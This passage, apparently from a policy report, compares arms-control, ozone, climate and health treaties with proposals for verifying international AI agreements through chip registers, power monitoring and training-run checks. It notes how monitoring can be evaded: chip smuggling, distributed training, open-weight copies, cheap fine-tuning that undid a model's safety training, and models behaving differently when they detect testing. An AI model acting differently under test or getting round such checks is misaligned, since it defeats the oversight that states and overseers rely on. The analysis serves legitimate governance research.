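Some scholars give the treaty's design much less credit. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and companies that had a substitute to sell stood to gain from a ban. By the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates at the time, the United States also had reason to act alone. The agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and avoid harm worth about $1.4 trillion, mostly from skin cancer, even if no other country made cuts.

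In 1997, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country acted only in its own interest. They suggested that the treaty might have been largely symbolic at first.

That account is convincing for the rich countries' first steps, but less so for what followed. For one thing, the substitutes were not ready. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it seemed likely again. Durwood Zaelke, who heads a Washington institute that campaigns for fast climate measures, makes a similar point in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10*. He argues that manufacturers had a reason to invest because binding schedules showed when the market for the old chemicals would shrink. American law alone might have had some of this effect, but it could not have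 guaranteed a worldwide market for substitutes.

Developing countries provide better evidence because the two explanations predict different outcomes there. If cheap substitutes were enough, China and India should have switched in the 1990s, when rich countries had already done so and the substitutes were on sale. Instead, Chinese production kept growing for much of the decade, and the factories closed under agreements that paid for the closures. Some Chinese foam makers went back to banned CFC-11 in the 2010s because it was cheaper than the substitutes.

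A third piece of evidence is that the use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew where the treaty did not restrict it. Governments exempted chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw material for making other chemicals, because they expected little to escape and the use to decline. Feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to a study in *Nature Communications* described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimated that emissions from feedstocks could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The comparison with restricted uses is imperfect, since a factory that turns one chemical into another cannot replace its raw material as easily as a spray-can maker can.

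Low costs and concentrated production probably explain why the treaty was possible, and the money and trade rules explain much of why it became universal. The same tools are unlikely to work as well on a problem where the remedy costs far more. The ozone Fund has cost about $5 billion in 35 years. For climate change, rich countries promised in 2024 to raise $300 billion a year by 2035, and many developing countries called that too little.

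### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 copied the ozone treaty's binding schedules but not its trade rules. Governments negotiated targets only for industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels in 2008–2012.

The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Its Senate had voted 95 to 0, months before the Kyoto conference, against any treaty that would bind rich countries without binding developing ones. China, which overtook the United States in emissions during the following decade, had no target. By the second round, from 2013 to 2020, the countries with targets produced only about a seventh of the world's emissions.

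Most of the countries that accepted targets under the Kyoto Protocol met them. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first round had complied, nine of them by buying credits from abroad. The collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe made this easier, because it had cut emissions there before the treaty existed. Meanwhile, world emissions rose more than a third above their 1990 level.

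The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed the approach. Each government sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, and the agreement leaves the rest to political pressure. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* links this freedom to the agreement's wide membership, but also notes that governments can promise too little or make unrealistic promises, and that a government that has missed its own target may not want to criticise others.

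| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cuts | Members jointly | Members jointly, for industrialised countries | Each government for itself |
| Duty to achieve them | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | No |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Yes | No | No |
| Parties in 2026 | 198 | 192, none with a current target | 194 |
| Result | 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances phased out | Members with targets mostly met them while world emissions rose | World emissions close to a record, possibly levelling off |

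Only the United States, Iran, Libya and Yemen are now outside the Paris Agreement. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reported from the UN's annual review that world emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. That was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, too small a change to show whether emissions have peaked.

The review's path for minimising overshoot of 1.5°C requires emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges, if governments fully kept them, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent, at most a third of that. The gap between what governments pledge and what their policies would achieve seemed to narrow this year, but mostly because the UN stopped counting the American pledge.

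The Paris Agreement still has some claim to success. In 2015, forecasts based on existing policies were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the latest such forecast is 2.8°C. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the agreement, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper in the same decade, partly through Chinese industrial policy that had other aims.

The most recent climate conference ended in Antalya on 22 November without an overall deal. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, governments settled 36 narrower items but could not agree on what to say about fossil fuels. The EU has meanwhile acted alone on trade. Since January 2026, its imports of steel, cement and a few other goods have incurred a charge based on the carbon emitted in making them. The charge rewards countries for taxing carbon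 at home but not for joining the Paris Agreement, because it applies to members and non-members alike.

### Nuclear help and vaccine shares

Some treaties offer members a benefit in return for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In exchange, members that can help the others with peaceful nuclear energy must do so, and the five nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate on disarmament. The best-known form of help is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and reactor safety.

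The offer of civilian nuclear technology sometimes brought in states that mattered. In the early 1970s South Korea was considering a weapons programme and also wanted to buy power reactors. Canada and the United States made it clear that sales and loans depended on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Korea ratified it in 1975. American soldiers were also stationed there, so South Korea risked losing military protection as well as reactors.

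Peaceful nuclear help, offered as a reward for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, can also help states build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use before the treaty existed. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that states that received more of the IAEA's technical help were more likely to start weapons programmes. But states that want a bomb may ask for more help, which would make the effect of the help look stronger than it is. The reward is also no longer limited to members. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to let India buy reactors and fuel, although it had never joined.

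Under the nuclear bargain, states with nuclear weapons share the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and other states agree not to acquire the weapons. The bargain has done little to restrain the nuclear-armed states.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions, rests on a different exchange. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, which often appear in poorer countries, and those countries want a share of the resulting vaccines. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce during a pandemic for the World Health Organization to distribute according to need. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

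Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. The dispute led governments to agree in 2011 on a scheme for pandemic influenza, under which companies sign contracts promising to supply vaccines. No influenza pandemic has tested the scheme yet.

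Governments left the details of the 2025 exchange to an annex and gave negotiators until May 2026 to write it. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. In the sessions of late 2025 and early 2026, African and other developing countries wanted companies to sign standard contracts before using the samples or sequences, and to owe some benefits outside pandemics too. European countries with large drug industries wanted fewer fixed obligations, arguing that companies would otherwise stay away. The United States, home to several leading vaccine makers, has left the World Health Organization and took no part.

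### What AI could offer

Three kinds of offer recur in discussions of AI: money to build up skills, shared computing power, and access to the models themselves.

Guterres's proposed $3 billion fund would add to a UN-supported network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. Part of the aim is to let countries test models themselves. Berliner Zeitung reported that panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said models did markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English may therefore miss problems in those languages.

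In Europe, more than thirty countries fund supercomputers together and let researchers and small companies use them. For poorer regions, shared regional computing is still only a proposal. A $3 billion fund would buy 60,000 advanced AI chips if each costs about $50,000 once installed with its building, cooling and network. The largest single clusters already have several times as many. The fund's chips would be useful for testing and adapting models, but not for training a frontier model.

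Access to models might be worth more. A developer that keeps a model's weights and runs it on its own servers can withdraw access, but a supplier of nuclear reactors could hardly do that once a reactor was running. Access would therefore be a safer reward than a reactor. But companies already sell most models to customers almost anywhere, so the reward would have to be something extra, such as early use of a model to repair weaknesses in a country's banks or power grid. The same model might find weaknesses in a neighbour's systems, and governments that relied on it would depend on a foreign company. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have control instead, with the right to shut off what they have bought as a condition of purchase.

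These offers could well bring in most of the world, which would be useful. A country that depends on a shared computing centre has a reason not to host a developer that is avoiding rules elsewhere. It could also supply incident reports and test results in its own languages. AI developers need these less than vaccine makers need pathogen samples, though, and have so far managed without most such reports.

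Money, technology and trade penalties would give the United States and China little reason to join. Both already have far more computing power than the UN fund could buy, and they would be its donors. A Harvard International Review article argues that an AI treaty could have the same problem as the Kyoto Protocol, with the countries that contribute most to the risk staying out. Its example is the Council of Europe's convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified and China has not signed. The alternative is to let each country set its own pledges, as in the Paris Agreement. Companies already tried roughly this in Seoul, where each promised to define its own intolerable risks.

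Trade rules modelled on those of the ozone treaty would be stronger, and the main question is who would apply them. The ozone treaty's trade ban worked because the United States and Western Europe were members from the beginning. An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once its members had a given share of the world's computing power. The United States has 75 per cent of the capacity of the largest known clusters and China has 15 per cent, so the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. Only a threshold above 85 per cent would require both countries to join, and that would give each of them a veto over the treaty.

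Other countries do control things the leaders need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. In theory, a group of supplier countries could sell only to countries that accepted common rules. I would not expect them to try this against the United States, because they rely on its military protection and its parts, and because it threatened tariffs in 2025 over a charge on ships' emissions. They have already joined it in restricting sales to China, though.

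The two leading states would each probably value the other's restraint more than any fund or shared data centre. The American estimates for CFCs also suggest that a government needs less persuading when it is convinced of the harm to its own citizens. But a promise of restraint from one state is worth little to the other unless the other can check whether it is being kept.

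## Checking that states comply: inspection and monitoring

Verification means gathering evidence, by inspection, measurement or reporting, on whether a party keeps an agreement. The IAEA runs the most developed system, which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civil nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility, so the system's effectiveness depends heavily on what inspectors check and when.

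### From declaration to conclusion

The state must first tell the agency how much nuclear material it holds and where. For each reactor, fuel plant or store, the state fills in a questionnaire on the building's layout, how material moves through it and how the operator keeps accounts. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches this description. They then divide the site into areas where they can measure all the nuclear material that goes in and out.

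The accounting works much like a bank statement. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 55 kg, it should now hold 105 kg. If the measured amount is 104.5 kg, inspectors have to judge whether half a kilogram is missing or the scales are slightly off. A 1 per cent error would be about 1 kg, so the scales could explain the difference. But at a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kg, which by the agency's estimate could be enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone therefore cannot show that no plutonium is missing from a plant of that size.

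Seals and cameras fill some of the gap. Once inspectors have counted the contents of a store, they fix a numbered seal to the door and leave a camera running. At the next visit, the seal will show whether anyone has opened the door, though it cannot stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the recording has no breaks, the old count still stands. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if it is lost, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

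During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items and test a sample of them for substitution. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths for laboratory analysis. Uranium dust is very hard to clean away, and a single particle can show the uranium's enrichment level, meaning its share of the isotope uranium-235. That share is 0.7 per cent in nature and about 90 per cent in most uranium weapons. In 2003, wipes from Iran picked up particles of highly enriched uranium, which the government had not declared. Iran said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency later accepted that this probably explained most of them.

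Each year the agency draws a conclusion for each state, and for 2025 it did so for 179 states. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that for 75 of these states, the agency had reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. For most of the others, the agency could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

### How much material, and how soon

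The IAEA plans its checks around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The time the agency has to detect a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

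| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as a pure compound or mixture | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

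A state that stores 40 kg of plutonium as oxide powder has five significant quantities of 8 kg each, and could turn the powder into bomb parts within about three weeks. Inspectors would therefore aim to check the store every month, closely enough to have a good chance of noticing if 8 kg were missing. If the plutonium were still inside used fuel, checks every three months would be enough, because the state would first have to separate it from intensely radioactive waste.

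These deadlines are loose enough that a state could divert plutonium metal the day after a visit and finish making bomb parts before the next one. But the conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the bomb, and it would have had to hide that work too.

The quantities are also open to dispute. The US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, half the agency's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that if the agency halved its figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money. The 8 kg figure therefore reflects what governments will fund as well as physics.

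### What Iraq did not declare

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. The accounts for its declared material were in order.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They found that the government had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods at once. One used calutrons, a type of giant electromagnetic machine that the United States had used in the 1940s and most experts considered obsolete. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had previously not been entitled to enter.

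Iraq resisted giving up the programme. In June 1991, soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying calutron parts away. That September, officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to hand back documents about the weapons work. In 1995, Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had also planned to seize the inspected fuel from its research reactors and make a bomb quickly, but the war interrupted that plan.

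Inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but they also needed to know whether it was complete. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began a programme to find out how to check both. It could introduce some measures under its existing powers, but others needed new consent from states, so in 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and compare the state's account with satellite images and trade data.

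The broader conclusion requires an Additional Protocol. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the IAEA. Brazil and Egypt did not. The protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it, although refusing may attract attention.

### Iran in 2026

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. They could still visit its declared enrichment plants, so they still knew how much uranium it had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Shafaq News, citing a Reuters report on the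 agency's findings, likewise said the stock was enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

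Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the agency considers 13 of them undamaged by the 2025 strikes. Yet in 2026 inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again in September. They do not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is, as four Western governments complained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

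Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in February that the attacks on its nuclear sites had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the agency's November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevented the visits and accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency normally aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but its inspectors have not seen Iran's for about a year and a half. In its latest report, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted none of its declared material.

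Inspectors reported Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent in detail for years, whereas Iraq's programme had been secret. The inspectors lost track of the uranium when other states bombed the Iranian sites and Iran then refused to let them back.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 members to declare any chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watches the destruction and inspects ordinary chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

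The convention also has a procedure for undeclared sites. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a place in another member's territory, at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. The host may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation.

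No government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A state that requests one publicly accuses another, risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. Governments have had reasons to ask. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017, and less than six months later somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Syria left part of its arsenal out of its declaration.

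The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members rely on national promises, voluntary exchanges of information and consultation. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. According to Wasil and colleagues, the outside world learned of it from defectors.

Biological weapons are harder to count than nuclear material. A laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from a tiny sample within days, so inspectors have no threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear inspections. Much of the equipment is also used to make vaccines. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that included declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would put trade secrets and national security at risk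 and would not catch a country that was cheating. Changing the inspections might have met either objection, but it would have made the other worse, because visits strict enough to catch more cheating would also have exposed more secrets.

### Why rivals rarely accept inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, builds a general theory around this dilemma. It starts from the puzzle that two rivals who both build weapons often end up much poorer and no safer relative to each other, yet seldom agree to keep the same balance at a lower cost, as they should be able to do.

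Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side complies, but not so much that it endangers the side being watched. Suppose a rival would have to see half of a country's military sites to be confident of catching a violation, but could plan a successful attack after seeing a third. No amount of inspection would then satisfy both countries, and they would keep arming. If satellites let the rival detect violations after visiting only a quarter of the sites, an agreement would become possible.

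They tested the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that failures of arms control in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq is the most striking of the three because Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and still obstructed inspectors for years. Complete openness would have proved that it had complied, but it would also have exposed the security services that protected Saddam and shown Iran and the United States how weak the country was. The fear of exposure had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

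The first Cold War agreements on nuclear missiles mainly covered things that satellites could count, such as silos and submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed extensive visits by each other's inspectors only near the end of the Cold War. Under the 1991 START treaty, they stationed inspectors around the clock outside some missile factories. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits, which Russia halted in August 2022 during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

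The theory is hard to apply to individual cases, because a government that refuses inspections in order to cheat will also claim that inspectors threaten its security. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for the 2025 bombing, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Iran's refusal comes from that grievance and how much from a wish to hide uranium. Either way, a government asked to list its most valuable sites for inspectors will probably remember that Iran's were bombed.

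Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in 2023 to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They expect agreements to be hardest when a technology, like AI, is used throughout the economy and outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors would then have to see a great deal.

### What outsiders could observe of AI

None of the AI texts that governments have signed lets one state inspect another, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspection might involve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the job into checking that developers use their declared computing power as they say, and checking that nobody is using undeclared computing power, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The IAEA had to learn the same distinction in Iraq, between a correct declaration and a complete one.

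Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of the comparison object, among other things, that AI is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that it helps to learn which nuclear methods would fail for AI, and material accounting is a good example.

Advanced chips are physical objects, and fewer than two dozen factories made them in 2023, so governments could register each one and track it from the factory to the scrapyard. This kind of accounting can detect the diversion of plutonium because material goes missing. It would not reveal that chips had been used in a forbidden training run, because they would still be in their racks afterward.

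The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at the speeds developers achieve in practice. Inspectors who counted the chips once a month might find every one in place and learn nothing about the training run, so they would also need to know what the chips had been doing between visits.

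Power use gives some clues about large training runs, which draw a lot of electricity for weeks on end. Satellites can also pick up the heat of a big data centre. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that climate models and other heavy computing look much the same on an electricity meter, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Software can recognise AI training more accurately if it also sees network traffic and how busy the chips are. In one test on ten types of model, it was 95 per cent accurate. But when violations are rare, many of the jobs it flags would be false alarms. If 20 out of 1,000 large computing jobs broke the rules, a method that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 others. The operators in the test were also not trying to hide anything.

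Inspectors could check a training run if the developer saved copies of the model at regular intervals and kept a record of the training data. They would pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat them and see whether they got the same result. Researchers have shown that this works in principle, but they do not yet have a secure and efficient procedure for the largest runs.

A digital fingerprint of the model file could show that a developer released the same model it tested for safety, but not that the tests were adequate or that the model behaves the same way in use as it did when it could detect that it was being tested.

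Inspectors cannot see an idea for a more efficient training method, which may let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. They also cannot track copies of a finished model, which is just a large file. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, stresses that monitoring big data centres reveals little about models that people download and run on their own machines. By 2025 Hugging Face alone offered more than two million models. Researchers showed that ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine the safety training of a commercial model.

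Chips can also be smuggled. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips. Running at full speed in one place, they could reach the EU threshold in about three weeks. Ansari adds that companies have already trained small models on computers spread over several continents, so gathering chips in one place may become less necessary.

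### How ready the methods are

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, check claims about it or restrict its use, and rated how far engineers had developed each one. The table lists those that matter most for checking compliance with an agreement.

| Method | What it would show | Ansari's rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Number and type of chips, and how operators use them | Ready now | Takes many people and cannot run continuously |
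| Power monitoring | Existence of large data centres | Ready now for rough detection | Cannot tell training from other heavy computing |
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Ready now | Covers only that company's machines |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Depends on all the main producers taking part |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Not yet proved against a determined state |
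| Counters built into chips | How much computing a training run used | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether a developer trained a model as claimed | Needs research | No proven procedure at full scale |
| Secure areas inside chips that certify results | Which tests a developer ran, with what outcome | Needs research | Does not yet work across large clusters |

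The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal travels at most 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so if a chip replies to a server within four thousandths of a second, it must be within 600 km of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. One study that Ansari cites estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Ansari concludes that the methods treaties most need are the least ready. Built-in counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, inspectors could begin relying on the counters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that more countries may be making advanced chips by then, in which case a few governments could no longer insist on the new design.

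Other proposals judge verification methods to be about as ready, but draw more hopeful conclusions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, goes furthest. It proposes a "pause button" that would combine registers and audits with chips that block computing beyond a fixed amount. It claims that credible mechanisms exist, but concedes that not all of them are ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

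States could begin with people, registers and electricity meters, much as the IAEA began with ledgers and seals. Ansari suggests also borrowing the IAEA's standard that monitoring equipment need not be impossible to break into, provided that a break-in leaves traces. This would catch some cheats, but it would probably deter companies more than governments, which could refuse to let inspectors see the traces.

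### Secrets and informants

Physical inspection again raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors who could see enough of a training run to confirm that it complies might also see the developer's methods, its customers' data or the model itself, which a rival could copy. Monitoring equipment inside chips raises the same fear. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold there had hidden functions for tracking them or shutting them down. Several verification proposals would need such functions.

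Computing, unlike missile sites, offers a way to limit what inspectors need to see. In principle, a secure area inside a chip could certify that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the run. This might make an agreement possible where ordinary inspection would be too intrusive. Both states would first have to trust the chip, though, and one of them would probably have designed it.

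People are another source of evidence. Three of the six verification layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely on them, through whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Human sources have a rather good record. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, a defector gave American officials a lead on Iraq's calutrons, and an Iranian exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002. A large AI project needs many engineers, some of whom may object to what it is doing and report it.

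Informants can also be wrong or lie. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government relied on an Iraqi refugee in Germany who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons and later admitted he had made them up. UN inspectors who returned to Iraq that winter found no such laboratories, although the United States invaded before they had finished. An engineer's tip about a secret training run would be most useful if inspectors already had the right to visit the data centre to check it.

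## Warning other states of accidents

A warning about an accident has to arrive while other countries can still disconnect a system, test travellers or tell people to stay indoors, whereas inspectors can be useful even when they uncover a violation months later. But the government that knows most about an accident often has the most reason to keep quiet, because reporting it can bring blame, lawsuits and lost trade.

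A warning system therefore has to be set up before an accident happens. Governments need an agreed definition of the events they must report, or each will decide that its own accident was too small to mention. They also need a duty to report those events by a set deadline, and somebody available at any hour to take the reports. Those who report, including states, companies, and individual doctors and engineers, need some protection from being punished for it.

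### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Swedish officials ruled out their own reactors as the source, worked out from the wind that the fallout came from the Soviet Union, and asked the Soviet government about it. The Soviet government at first denied knowing of any accident, then admitted that evening, in a statement a few sentences long, that one had happened.

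Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the IAEA on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an early warning system in May. The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in January 1985.

Under the convention, a state must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and if the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. It must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected of the time, place and nature of the accident. It then provides details of the cause, the size of the release and the weather. Each member names a contact point that answers around the clock.

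The convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation threshold for reporting, so the state that had the accident judges whether it has to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. French specialists traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and a large international study later pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident there, and no government reported one. The levels in the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that it had nothing to report even if Mayak was the source.

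Much of the pressure to report an accident probably comes from the ease of detecting it rather than from the convention. Any country with the right instruments can detect a large radioactive release within days, so a government gains little by hiding one.

### The 24-hour rule for disease

An outbreak can spread for weeks before anybody abroad notices. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, originally dealt with this through a short list of diseases. By the time SARS emerged in southern China in late 2002, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on it. Governments replaced the regulations in 2005, and the new version included a test that works for a disease nobody has seen before. Officials ask four questions about an event:

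- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event. It must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finishing the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria. These are a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

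On 31 December 2019, the health commission in the Chinese city of Wuhan posted a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. The answer to the first two questions was therefore yes, which was enough to require a report. WHO learned of the cases from the notice and from a mailing list that tracks outbreaks. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rule allows.

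On the day of China's reply, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by then, but it became public only on 11 January, when one team released it without waiting for official permission.

WHO's advisers disagreed on 22 and 23 January 2020 about whether to call the COVID-19 outbreak an international emergency, and WHO declared one on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared it by 22 January. Earlier notice from China would have given other countries more time, but the panel also found that many governments wasted February waiting to see what would happen.

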